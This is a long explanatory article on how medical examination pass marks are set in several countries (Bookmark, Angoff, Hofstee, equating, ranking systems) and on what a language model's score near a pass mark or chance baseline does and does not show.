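# Passing marks in medical examinations and what a score near the pass mark says about an AI model

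## What a pass in a medical examination certifies

Regulators and training bodies use medical examinations to decide which students and doctors may move on to the next stage of a medical career. Most written examinations consist of multiple-choice questions, and many have a pass mark, the lowest score that counts as good enough. Since 2023 researchers have also given these examinations to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have described the models as passing or failing, as they would a student. A pass has a fairly definite meaning for a medical student, because people know what the student has already done and what comes next. It is harder to say what a pass means for an AI model, especially when the score is close to the pass mark.

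The pass mark is also called the cut score. Testing specialists call a single question an item, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice item are distractors. A good distractor tempts someone who half knows the subject. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, translate an item from a Spanish exam paper in which a former smoker with chronic lung disease develops clubbed fingertips, and the candidate must choose the most plausible cause. The answer is lung cancer. Pulmonary fibrosis, one of the distractors, can also cause clubbing, but less suddenly.

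### Three kinds of examination

Licensing examinations control entry to the medical profession. The American one, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), has three parts. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 has about 280 items on the basic sciences behind medicine. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge has about 316 items on the clinical science a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 concerns unsupervised practice. It takes two days and has about 410 multiple-choice items and 13 or 14 computer-simulated cases. Candidates may take it only after passing the other two steps and earning a medical degree. A claim that a model "passed the USMLE" can therefore refer to three rather different standards, and the Step 2 standard is explicitly for supervised practice.

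Candidates typically need to answer about 60 percent of the items correctly to pass a Step, though the exact figure varies between Steps and between versions of the same Step. The examination is criterion-referenced, which means the examiners compare each candidate with a set standard rather than with other candidates. If everyone met the standard in a given year, everyone would pass. Since January 2022 the programme has reported Step 1 results only as pass or fail, as USMLE's *Score reporting* page explains, so the reported result doesn't distinguish a narrow pass from a high one.

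Canada's counterpart is the Medical Council of Canada Qualifying Examination Part I (MCCQE Part I), which students take at the end of medical school. It has 230 items, including 20 trial items that don't count toward the score. It too is criterion-referenced, and a panel of 23 physicians recommended its pass mark in 2025.

Entry examinations for residency, the years of paid specialist training in a hospital or clinic, instead rank candidates for a limited number of posts. Spain's is the MIR (*Médico Interno Residente*). For the sitting of January 2027, Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (2026) offers 9,676 training posts in medicine and gives candidates four and a half hours for 200 items with four options each, plus ten in reserve. A right answer earns three points, a wrong answer loses one, and a blank scores zero. The examination makes up 90 percent of the final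 mark and the candidate's university record the other 10. Candidates choose a specialty and a hospital in order of rank until the places run out.

Such a ranking is norm-referenced, meaning that the value of a score depends on what everybody else scored. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues estimated where Gemma-3-27B, a freely downloadable language model from Google, would have ranked in two successive years. In the 2023 examination it scored 142.7 net marks (right answers minus a third of the wrong ones) and ranked around 1,628th. In the 2024 examination it scored only 130.7 but ranked around 626th. The second estimate rests on less data and probably ranks the model too high, but a lower score can still earn a better rank. To "pass the MIR" is therefore a loose expression, because what matters is which posts are still open when a candidate's turn comes.

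Doctors take specialist certification examinations at the end of residency. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) describes Poland's examination, the PES (*Państwowy Egzamin Specjalizacyjny*), as the culmination of a doctor's specialist training. The PES has a multiple-choice paper and an oral examination. Doctors who pass, and who have completed the required courses and training periods, are recognised as specialists and may practise their specialty independently. Of the examinations described here, the PES comes closest to certifying independent specialist work, and it is the only one in which an examiner talks to the candidate.

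The categories overlap a little. Foreign graduates who want a Canadian residency must first pass the MCCQE Part I, so for them a licensing examination is also an entry examination. Criterion-referenced and norm-referenced standards overlap too. The Canadian panel checked its recommended mark against the failure rates its members thought acceptable, which is a norm-referenced consideration.

### What else the candidate must have

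None of these examinations alone makes someone a practising doctor. In the United States, state medical boards issue licences, and FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the federation of those boards, describes the other requirements. Every board requires a medical degree and at least one year of training after it, and some require two or three. Graduates of foreign medical schools often need more training. AMA's *State licensure board requirements for international medical graduates* lists 12 states that require two years of American or Canadian training and 25 that require three. Boards also review applicants' work history, malpractice judgments, criminal convictions and health. Before granting a full licence, most boards issue a permit that lets trainees treat patients only under supervision in their residency. The full licence covers medicine in general. Specialty certification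 is separate, and most American physicians obtain it although the law does not require it.

The Medical Council of Canada's *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025) defines a pass as demonstrating the knowledge, skills and abilities needed "to enter supervised clinical practice in Canada". It also describes the minimally competent candidate, the imagined person who only just deserves to pass and whom the panel kept in mind while choosing the mark. This candidate can assess and manage common problems, spots life-threatening ones, recognises the limits of their own knowledge and knows how to get urgent help for a patient. They are ready for the next stage of development "beginning in a supervised environment".

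A multiple-choice paper can hardly test that last trait, because a candidate who guesses correctly fills in the same box as one who knows the answer. The council can still include the trait in its definition because candidates have spent years in medical school, where teachers watched them with patients, and the hospitals that hire them will keep watching them.

In Canada, passing the examination now counts for more towards the Medical Council of Canada's own qualification, the Licentiate. Until January 2026 a doctor also needed twelve months of postgraduate training. The council has removed that condition, so the Licentiate now requires only a pass and a verified medical degree (*Important update to LMCC eligibility and issuance starting January 26, 2026*, 2026). But the Licentiate is not a licence to practise. Provincial and territorial authorities grant licences and set their own requirements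 (Medical Council of Canada, *Pathways to licensure*).

Spain's health ministry admits people to the medical paper, the MIR, only if they already hold a degree that qualifies them to practise as physicians, so the MIR sorts doctors into training posts and does not decide who is a doctor. In Poland, doctors complete their supervised years before the specialist examination. The order varies, but in all four countries the written paper is one of several checks. A pass mark near 60 percent looks reasonable for a graduate who has completed clinical placements and is about to start work under a senior colleague, though it would look alarming if the paper were the only check.

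### From a score to a decision

Going from an examination score to a decision to let someone treat patients requires several assumptions. Michael Kane, one of the main writers on measurement theory, divides this reasoning into a chain of four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) use this scheme in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* to examine what a model's examination score supports.

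For a student in Canada who has just passed, the scoring inference is that her mark correctly records her answers against a correct key. Examining bodies try to ensure this. In Spain, for example, a commission strikes out faulty questions and replaces them from ten reserve items. The generalization inference is that she would have done about as well on another version of the paper, with different items on the same subjects. The extrapolation inference is that her performance on the paper carries over to the ward, so that if she can pick the right option about chest pain on a screen, she can also recognise chest pain in a frightened patient who describes it badly. The decision inference is that, if the other three hold, it is sensible to let her start supervised work. The argument can be no stronger than its weakest inference.

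For a student, extrapolating from the exam to clinical competence is the largest step, but her clinical placements and teachers' reports also provide evidence of that competence. A language model that takes the same exam has a score but no comparable evidence. García-Hidalgo and colleagues assessed the four inferences for a set of models. They accepted the scoring because the recorded answers matched the official key. They judged the evidence for generalization limited, partly because they ran each model setup only once. They considered clinical competence untested, and their study did not validate any clinical decision. They also said that none of this invalidates the examinations for human candidates.

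Samuel Messick, another theorist of testing, described two ways in which a score can mean something other than what its users think. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test captures too little of the ability in question. The MCCQE Part I is an example. Until April 2025, it included 38 clinical cases in which candidates chose from short menus or wrote brief answers. The council then removed the cases, leaving only multiple-choice questions. The council maintains that these questions still test clinical decision-making, and to some degree they must. But coming up with a diagnosis unprompted differs from recognising it in a list, and a multiple-choice examination can test little of the former.

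The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, where something besides the intended ability affects the score. Fatigue is one example. The same Canadian reform shortened the examination, in part because research had found that candidates feel more mentally tired in long ones, even if their performance does not always drop. If a tired candidate misses an item on kidney failure that she would have got right an hour earlier, her score partly measures stamina. A model does not tire, but the text it learned from may have included the items or close variants of them, which would raise its score for reasons unrelated to medical skill. García-Hidalgo and colleagues used examination papers sat in January 2026 and still could not rule this out.

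### How models came to "pass"

The claim that a model had passed a medical examination became familiar in 2023, with ChatGPT and the USMLE. Accounts of that first result differ. García-Hidalgo and colleagues write that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, reached the passing threshold, while Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues write that it approached the pass mark. The score was close enough to the pass mark that the choice of verb largely determines whether readers think the model passed.

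GPT-4, OpenAI's next model after ChatGPT, soon removed the ambiguity on that examination when it beat the threshold by more than 20 points. Scores rose similarly on other countries' examinations. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 45 studies from 17 countries in which GPT-3.5 averaged 58 percent and GPT-4 81 percent. On Spain's MIR, GPT-3.5 scored about 51 percent. The meta-analysis concluded that GPT-4 was still not suitable for unsupervised use, which suggests its reviewers thought an examination score could establish little.

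Poland's specialist examination has a written and an oral part. Pokrywka and colleagues gave 297 of the written papers to three OpenAI models, one question at a time. GPT-3.5 passed none of them, while the newest version of GPT-4 they tested passed 222, or 75 percent. That version's scores varied widely by field, with about 82 percent on one geriatrics paper and 50 percent on one in paediatric dentistry. The study had no equivalent of the oral part, which a Polish doctor with the same written results would still have had to take.

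By 2026 the strongest models scored far above most pass marks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 94.8 percent of the items correctly across Spain's January 2026 exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. For such models, the interesting question is now what a high score means, not whether they pass.

Scores near the pass mark still occur, now mostly among small models. These matter to hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company and so need a model that runs on their own machines. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four small models on a single graphics card, using eight MIR papers with 1,552 scored questions. Three got between 73 and 76 percent right. The smallest, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 62 percent. That is slightly above the roughly 60 percent that the USMLE typically requires, although the USMLE is a different examination with different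 questions. On the January 2026 MIR paper, Qwen3-8B got 65.5 percent. By García-Hidalgo and colleagues' figures, the average human candidate got 65.3 percent on the same paper, counting blanks as wrong.

Both numbers need careful interpretation because candidates may leave an item blank to avoid the penalty, whereas the model answered everything. The researchers had also switched off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, so it might do better with that mode on. Even so, a hospital comparing the two numbers could easily conclude that the model is about as good as an average young doctor applying for residency.

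## How examining bodies set the pass mark

Most examining bodies set a pass mark by asking experienced doctors to predict how a barely adequate candidate would do on the questions, then converting the predictions into a mark. Testing specialists call this standard setting and have proposed more than 30 versions of it, according to *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. Different versions can give noticeably different marks for the same exam. The Medical Council of Canada published a detailed record of how it set a pass mark in 2025, from the first meeting to the final vote.

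### Canada's new mark

The council reviews its pass mark every five years, or sooner if the examination changes. It had set the existing mark in 2018 and needed a new one for the shorter, multiple-choice-only examination of April 2025. More than 580 physicians volunteered for the panel. The council chose 24, and 23 came to Ottawa on July 15 and 16, 2025. Eleven of them were family doctors.

The council split the panel into two subpanels, matched as closely as possible on years in practice, region, gender, specialty, place of training and ethnic background. The two groups worked in separate rooms. If they arrived at similar marks, that would be some evidence that a different set of doctors would have set a similar mark.

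The panellists trained on the first day. They answered 50 practice items, and nobody else saw their scores. They then spent about 45 minutes discussing the minimally competent candidate. The council's medical education adviser and two members of its Exam Oversight Committee had written the definition beforehand. Its opening claim is that someone with the lowest passing score "can be entrusted to provide safe patient care in the Canadian context". The facilitators asked the panellists what separates this person from an incompetent candidate and let the discussion run until everyone felt they had the same person in mind.

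On the second day they set the mark, using the Bookmark method. Each panellist received 210 items, one to a page, running from the easiest to the hardest. The order came from the statistics of real candidates' answers, which the council analyses with the Rasch model. This model puts a candidate's ability (θ) and an item's difficulty (β) on a single scale, and makes the chance of a right answer depend only on the gap between them:

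P = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

A candidate whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a chance of one half. The chance rises towards 1 as ability pulls ahead.

Panellists read from page one and placed a bookmark at the point beyond which the minimally competent candidate would have less than a 0.67 chance of answering correctly. The council considered 0.50 but preferred 0.67, partly because other testing programmes use it and partly because someone who meets the standard should have a better than even chance of answering correctly.

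The bookmark must then be converted to a score. Rearranging the Rasch formula gives θ − β = ln(P / (1 − P)), the log-odds of a right answer. When P is 0.67, the odds are 0.67 / 0.33, or about 2.03, and their natural logarithm is 0.708. A candidate therefore has a 0.67 chance of answering an item correctly when their ability is 0.708 above its difficulty. If a panellist bookmarks an item of difficulty 0.03, their pass mark is 0.03 + 0.708, or about 0.74.

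With a 50 percent chance instead of 67 percent, the same bookmark would have given a far lower mark of 0.03. If the council had asked panellists about a 50 percent chance, they would presumably have put their bookmarks on later pages, which would offset some of the difference. Whether it would offset all of it depends on how well people can tell a 50 percent chance from a 67 percent one when they imagine a stranger answering a question.

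The page number isn't the pass mark, because a candidate exactly at the mark would get some later items right and miss some earlier ones.

The panellists had three hours for the first round, and their individual marks varied widely, from −0.33 to 1.72. On an item of difficulty zero, the most lenient panellist's borderline candidate would have about a 42 percent chance of success and the strictest panellist's about 85 percent. The council took the median of each subpanel's marks, because a median is less sensitive to extreme marks than a mean, and averaged the two medians to get 0.58.

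Over lunch the staff calculated that a pass mark of 0.58 would have failed 3.7 percent of the 2,734 Canadian graduates who sat the examination for the first time in April 2025. They showed the panel this figure and the failure rates from the previous three springs, which had been between 5.7 and 6.9 percent. After a discussion, the panellists went back to their rooms and judged again.

| | Subpanel 1 | Subpanel 2 | Full panel | Canadian first-time candidates failing | All test-takers failing |
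|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 3.7% | 22.4% |
| Round 2 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 8.3% | 30.7% |

In the second round the individual marks were much closer together, between 0.39 and 1.15. The final mark was 0.74. Over the afternoon, the number of Canadian graduates who would fail rose from about 100 to about 227.

The questions had not changed between the rounds, but the panellists had talked to each other and seen the failure rates. Half of the 22 who answered a survey question about the failure rates said that these had influenced where they put the bookmark. In the first round, the panellists had also said that at least 6 percent of candidates ought to fail, but their mark would have failed fewer than that. Some of them may have moved the mark up for this reason. A wish to return to the historical failure rates can't be the whole explanation, though, because the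 second mark would have failed a larger share of candidates than had failed in the past.

The figure of 6 percent came from the Hofstee method, which the council used as a check. Panellists answered four questions about the examination as a whole:

- What is the highest pass mark you would accept, even if every candidate reached it?
- What is the lowest pass mark you would accept, even if no candidate reached it?
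- What is the highest failure rate you would accept?
- What is the lowest failure rate you would accept?

The staff averaged the answers and plotted them on a graph with the possible pass marks along the bottom and the failure rate up the side. A curve shows the share of real candidates who would fail at each pass mark. A straight line joins the point for the lowest pass mark and highest failure rate to the point for the highest pass mark and lowest failure rate. The Hofstee mark is where the line crosses the curve.

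In the second round, the acceptable marks ranged from 53 to 70 percent of items correct, which corresponds to abilities of 0.22 to 1.06. The acceptable failure rates ranged from 5 to 14 percent. The line crossed the curve at an ability of 0.74, the same as the Bookmark result.

This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the same 23 people gave both sets of answers in the same session, after seeing the results of the first round. The check shows that the panellists' judgements of individual items fitted their overall opinion of what the mark should be, but not that a different panel would have agreed. It also allows a rough conversion of the mark into a percentage, since interpolating between the two ends of the range puts 0.74 at around 63 or 64 percent of items correct.

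The two subpanels are better evidence. The council calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each subpanel's mark, taking into account how much its members disagreed. The intervals were 0.58 to 0.84 for the first subpanel and 0.63 to 0.90 for the second. They overlap a great deal, and the council concluded that the procedure would give similar results with other panels. But the first interval starts at 0.58, the round 1 mark, at which fewer than half as many Canadian graduates would have failed. The subpanels' marks were close on the ability scale, but small differences on that scale change whether quite a few people pass.

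On July 31 the Exam Oversight Committee unanimously approved a pass mark of 0.74. The council applied it to everyone who had sat the examination since April, so the first candidates took the exam before the pass mark was set.

### The Angoff method

The most common method for setting pass marks in medical education is the Angoff method, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff. For each item, judges estimate the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Judges who find this difficult can picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would answer correctly. The pass mark for the paper is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each item.

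Suppose three judges rate a paper of five items:

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The pass mark is 2.95 out of 5, or 59 percent. In a modified Angoff procedure, the judges can then revise their estimates, usually after a discussion or after seeing data from real candidates. Suppose they learn that only 60 percent of borderline candidates got item A right on an earlier paper. They lower their estimates for it to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65, which average 0.65, and the pass mark falls to 2.75, or 55 percent. On five items a candidate needs three right answers in either case, but on a 200-item paper the drop from 59 to 55 percent lowers the pass mark by eight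 questions.

*Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2* (McManus, Chis and colleagues, 2014) describes how pass marks were set for the membership examination of the British Royal Colleges of Physicians, which has two multiple-choice papers and a clinical examination with patients. From 2002 the colleges used a mixture of the Angoff and Hofstee methods for the written papers. Between five and eight examiners judged the first paper. They made their estimates alone, without the answers marked on the question paper. At the meeting, the examiners with the highest and lowest estimates for each question (the "hawk" and the "dove") explained their reasoning, and everyone could revise their estimates. If the question had appeared in an earlier paper, the examiners then learned how borderline candidates had done on it and could revise again.

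The colleges also fixed limits for the pass rate. For the first paper, between 30 and 40 percent of candidates had to pass. These limits came from the old norm-referenced examination, and the colleges never changed them while they used the method. For the second paper, the recommended mark fell outside the limits on 9 of 24 occasions. Each time, the colleges used the mark at the nearest limit, so the customary pass rate determined the result instead of the judges' estimates.

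Examining bodies feel they need such limits because Angoff judgements can be unreliable. McManus and colleagues cite research suggesting that when Angoff judges have data on real candidates, they rely on it too heavily, and that without it their estimates are close to random. Some of the MRCP examiners said that the numbers were "being plucked from thin air". *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* reports similar evidence from thirteen schools that shared 49 multiple-choice items in a 2014 benchmarking scheme. Correlations between the standards that pairs of schools set for these items ranged from −0.116 to 0.632. At the bottom of that range, knowing which items one school thought hard for a borderline student would not help predict which items another school thought hard.

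The Australian judges also tended to underestimate the difficulty of hard items and overestimate the difficulty of easy ones. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when the estimates are added up, so a total can be reasonable even when many of the item estimates are poor.

### Language models as judges

A typical MRCP panel session took seven to ten doctors a whole working day, which helps explain why researchers have asked whether language models could do the judging. Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, tried this at a medical school in Dubai. Ten faculty members and five language models (versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Google's medical model, MedGemma) rated the same 120 items from a second-year examination. Both groups had the correct answers, the same training material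 and the previous grades of the students about to take the examination.

The average mark was 69.1 percent for the faculty and 68.9 percent for the models. The faculty members disagreed with each other far more, with individual averages ranging from 59 to 81 percent, compared with 66 to 72 percent for the models. The models' estimates also correlated somewhat better with students' actual performance on each item (0.55, against 0.44 for the faculty), but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

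The researchers lowered both marks by the same allowance for measurement error, to 64.67 and 64.48 percent. On a 120-item paper, a student needs 78 right answers to reach either mark, so the same 52 of the 73 students were bound to pass under both.

The closeness of the two averages is more interesting, but there are reasons to be careful with it. Five models that learned from much the same text may agree because they share the same mistakes, as Kassab and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers ran each model only once. They describe the versions inconsistently (GPT-5.2 in one place, GPT-5.4 in another), which makes the study harder to repeat. Both groups also had the students' grades, and someone who knows roughly how strong a class is can guess a sensible overall mark without being good at judging individual questions.

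The definition of the minimally competent candidate may have encouraged this. Kassab and colleagues described a student with "knowledge which is sufficient for borderline pass", which is nearly circular, because judges who take it literally need to know the pass mark before they can picture the student. DeepSeek looked for students whose grades lay near the pass threshold. The Canadian definition at least describes what the candidate can do.

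*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) tested ten models without such help, comparing their difficulty ratings with the real difficulty of questions in Brazil's ENEM, the national examination that students take at the end of secondary school. The models were reasonably good at telling which questions were harder than others, but they were systematically off about how hard the questions were in absolute terms. An Angoff mark is a sum of absolute estimates, so such a consistent error would shift the pass mark. A model could still help a panel by sorting questions or flagging odd ones. Kassab and colleagues recommend using models only alongside human judges.

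### The American marks

In the United States, the USMLE Management Committee sets the pass mark for each of the three Steps. Its members include people with experience on state medical boards, medical school and residency teachers, practising physicians, residents and members of the public. They review each Step every three or four years. USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025) announced that the mark for Step 2 Clinical Knowledge would rise from 214 to 218. Six months earlier, the committee had reviewed Step 1 and left its mark unchanged (USMLE, *No change to minimum passing standard for Step 1*, 2024). At the previous review, it had raised the Step 1 mark from 194 to 196, effective January 2022. The Step 3 mark rose from 198 to 200 in January 2024.

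The committee considered four kinds of information in both of its latest reviews. It used recommendations from independent panels of physicians and educators, who judged the content of the examination much as the Canadian panel did. It also used surveys of residency directors, medical school teachers, state licensing representatives and examinees on whether the current mark was appropriate. The other two were trends in candidates' performance and the precision of the scores, including how this affects who passes and fails.

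The announcements omit the marks that the panels recommended and how the committee weighed the four against each other, so an outsider can see the result of an American review but can't retrace it as one can with the Canadian exercise. The result determined whether a few candidates passed, since a score of 216 on Step 2 was a pass on June 30, 2025 and a fail a day later.

### Why 218 is not a percentage

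Scores for Step 2 and Step 3 are reported on a scale from 1 to 300. Candidates typically need to answer about 60 percent of the items correctly to reach a pass mark of 218, even though 218 is 73 percent of 300. The examining body chooses the scale, and its numbers are more or less a matter of convenience. When Canada changed its scale in 2025, the reported pass mark rose from 226 to 439, although the standard rose only slightly, from an ability value of 0.68 to 0.74. The new scale runs from 300 to 600, with a mean of 450.

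Examining bodies use scaled scores because they can't write two papers of exactly the same difficulty. The Sheriff of Sodium's *How is the three-digit USMLE score calculated?* (2020), a post on a medical education blog, discusses figures from an American licensing examination with about 320 questions, which the blogger takes to be Step 2. On different versions, the average candidate answered between 73.4 and 74.8 percent of the questions correctly. That difference of four or five questions matters mainly to candidates near the pass mark, such as someone who missed it by two.

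The adjustment for this is called equating, and McManus and colleagues describe how it works for the MRCP. In 2008 the colleges adopted equating for the first written paper, using the Rasch model, which Canada also uses. They reused some questions from one sitting to the next. If the new candidates do better than earlier ones on the reused questions, the new candidates are stronger. If they do equally well on these but worse on the rest of the paper, the new questions are harder. The model puts all questions and candidates on one scale, with the reused questions as the anchor. The pass mark from the last sitting before the change came to 521 on this scale, and the colleges kept it at 521 from then on. For each new paper they calculate the percentage of correct answers that corresponds to 521.

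In a simplified example, the pass mark is an ability of 0.5 and every item on paper A has a difficulty of 0. By the Rasch formula, a candidate exactly at the mark answers 62 percent of the items correctly. If every item on paper B is slightly harder, with a difficulty of 0.2, the same candidate answers 57 percent correctly. For the two papers to demand the same ability, the percentage needed to pass must be 62 on paper A and 57 on paper B.

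Equating carries an existing standard forward but can't set the initial one. The MRCP's pass mark of 521 was the last mark produced by the old mixture of the Angoff and Hofstee methods. The colleges therefore still run an Angoff exercise every couple of years to compare with the equated mark, which their boards can change.

Giving a language model a set of licensing questions yields a raw percentage. To convert it to the three-digit scale, the tester would need to know how difficult those questions are for human candidates, and examining bodies usually keep that information to themselves. The tester is left with the rule of thumb that passing takes about 60 percent. A model that scores 75 percent would almost certainly have passed any version of the exam, but it is hard to know whether one that scores 61 percent would have.

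### Fixed marks, moving marks and rankings

Some countries fix the pass mark in their rules. Poland's specialist examination requires 60 percent, and China's licensing examination for doctors requires 360 points out of 600, or 60 percent. In Korea, candidates for a medical licence need 60 percent overall on the written examination and at least 40 percent in each subject.

A fixed mark is easy to understand, and a raw percentage is enough to decide whether somebody passed, or whether a language model would have. But a fixed mark doesn't adjust for difficulty, so 60 percent is harder to reach on a harder paper. In *Three controversies over item disclosure in medical licensure examinations*, critics of the Korean rule argue that it misclassifies candidates for this reason, and that the number passing can rise and fall with the difficulty of the paper.

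Kim, Kang and Park (2022), in *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, tried to find out what pass mark a panel would have set. A week after the January 2022 examination, they had 14 specialists judge all 320 items. They used a version of the Angoff method in which judges decide whether a borderline candidate would get each item right. The panel voted five times. In the first round the average mark was 217 items, which would have failed almost 12 percent of the candidates. After the panellists saw each other's votes and the resulting pass rates, the mark fell to 206, then 200, and ended at 198.

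| Method | Mark out of 320 | Candidates failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 60 percent rule | 192 | 3.4% |
| Angoff, after five rounds | 198 | 4.9% |
| Hofstee, second attempt | 204 | 6.7% |

About 3,300 people sat the examination, and moving from the rule to the Hofstee mark would have failed roughly 110 more of them. Still, the fixed rule's mark was only six questions away from the panel's, which is closer than one might expect for a round number with no particular justification. Perhaps the question writers know about the 60 percent rule and aim for it. The Korean panel lowered its mark between rounds after seeing that many candidates would fail, just as the Canadian panel raised its mark after seeing that few would. Both panels had a criterion-referenced task, but their views of a reasonable failure rate probably had some effect on the marks they set.

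Japan's licensing examination for physicians combines fixed and moving marks. The health ministry (MHLW) announces the criteria together with the results, and its *第119回医師国家試験の合格発表* (2025), the notice of results for the 119th examination, gives those for 2025. Candidates needed at least 160 out of 200 points, a fixed 80 percent, on a compulsory section where a clinical question counts three times as much as a general one. They also needed at least 221 out of 300 on the remaining questions, where the mark varies. However high their total, they could choose no more than three "contraindicated" options, meaning answers that a doctor must not give.

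The mark for the remaining questions changes every year. The table uses the same notice and those for 2021, 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Mark on the remaining questions | As a percentage | All candidates passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 209 of 300 | 69.7% | 91.4% |
| 2022 | 214 of 297 | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| 2024 | 230 of 300 | 76.7% | 92.4% |
| 2025 | 221 of 300 | 73.7% | 92.3% |

The mark moved by seven percentage points, while the pass rate moved by only one. In 2026 the rate was 91.6 percent, according to Obunsha's *2026年 医師国家試験の合格率は91.6％！* (2026), a Japanese educational publisher's summary of the ministry's data. The ministry might choose the mark so that about nine in ten candidates pass, or it might adjust the mark accurately for difficulty while the candidates are about equally good every year. Either could produce this pattern, and the figures alone aren't enough to tell which is right.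 A score of 73 percent on this part was enough in 2022 but too low in 2024 and 2025, so a claim that a language model reached the Japanese mark needs to specify the year.

Spain's MIR ranks candidates. A commission of seven approves the questions and the answer key, and rules on candidates' complaints about them. Up to six experts advise the commission. Under the order in BOE (2026), Spain's official gazette, they must declare that they have no ties to the private academies that coach candidates. Their duties concern whether the questions are sound and the answers right, and do not include judging what a borderline doctor would know.

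The MIR also has a minimum score. Agencia ICAL (2026), a Spanish news agency, reported that only candidates who had reached the minimum and held a place in the ranking could take part in a later round for unfilled posts. But reaching the minimum does not guarantee a post. semFYC (2026), the Spanish society of family medicine, reported that all 2,544 family medicine posts in 2026 were filled in the main round, the last by the candidate ranked 14,924th. That rank was in practice the pass mark for family medicine that year, and nobody could have known it on the day of the examination.

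### Is the mark arbitrary?

Pass marks can be criticised as a matter of opinion, however many rounds of voting go into them, and a Korean study supports this objection. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had six professors set a pass mark for the same 250 items using four methods. The Angoff method gave 71.3 percent, Bookmark 64.5, Ebel 62.2 and Hofstee 62. The professors reached the Angoff mark by judging each item separately, and it was higher than the 70 percent they gave in their Hofstee answers as the highest acceptable mark.

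Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, found an even larger gap for Korean nurses. Sixteen nursing professors used the method to set pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8 on two mock papers, against the usual 60. Either the real examination has been passing many people who should fail, or trained experts can set a pass mark about 15 points too high.

Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the Angoff method in principle. Judges using the method estimate how difficult a question is for a borderline candidate, but Burr and colleagues think they should judge how important it is to know the answer. If borderline candidates usually get a question wrong although every doctor ought to know the answer, the question lowers the pass mark under the Angoff method but would raise it under their proposal.

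Defenders of standard setting mostly accept that judgement is unavoidable. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, found that the proportion of candidates passing varied considerably with the method. They still defended the modified Angoff method because it replaces a grossly arbitrary choice with a reasoned one that is "open to inquiry". Kim and colleagues make a similar case for replacing the Korean rule. An examining body has to set a pass mark, and it can at least have qualified people set it, tell them what it is for, and record how they set it.

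I think this reply is a good one as far as it goes.

The Canadian record is useful because outsiders can see that the failure rate more than doubled between two rounds of voting, and can ask why. A pass mark fixed by regulation has no comparable record for critics to examine. But even a well-documented mark can't be more accurate than the judgements used to set it.

McManus and colleagues, following Kane, propose a harder test: a better way of setting the pass mark should make results on one examination predict later results better. They complain that hardly anyone checks this. In their own data, the correlation between the two written papers rose after equating replaced the judges, from 0.618 to 0.651 for British graduates and from 0.553 to 0.614 for the others. The gains are small, and the candidates before and after the change were different people. Neither group showed a clear change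 in how well the written papers predicted results in the clinical examination with patients.

The Canadian panellists pictured a graduate about to start supervised work, and they read the questions in order of difficulty for human candidates. Anyone who applies the same pass mark to a language model would need a separate argument that this reasoning holds for the model too.

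## What a chance baseline such as 21.9 percent means

Someone with no medical training who picks answers at random on a multiple-choice paper with four options per item will get about a quarter of the items right. Testing specialists call this expected score the chance baseline. Studies of language models often report it next to the model's score so that readers can see how many marks the model could have earned by guessing.

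If every question has k options, the chance baseline is 1/k. If the number of options varies, the baseline is the average of 1/k over all the questions. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) uses this definition for 3,842 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. Of these, 3,822 have four options and 20 have three, so the baseline is 25.04 percent.

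The mixture is more noticeable in MedAraBench, a collection of Arabic medical questions. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, used 4,927 of its questions, of which 3,966 have four options, 959 have five and 2 have six:

(3,966 × 1/4 + 959 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/6) / 4,927 = 0.240

A chance baseline of 21.9 percent can arise when a paper mixes four-option and five-option questions. For example, a 200-question paper with 76 four-option questions and 124 five-option questions has a baseline of (76 × 0.25 + 124 × 0.20) / 200 = 0.219, so someone guessing at random would get about 44 questions right on average.

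### A published 21.9 percent

That paper is only an illustration, but a real study reports the same figure. D'addario (2025), in *HealthQA-BR*, tested more than 20 language models on 5,632 questions from Brazilian examinations for doctors and other health workers, and compared the weakest models with "random chance (21.9%)".

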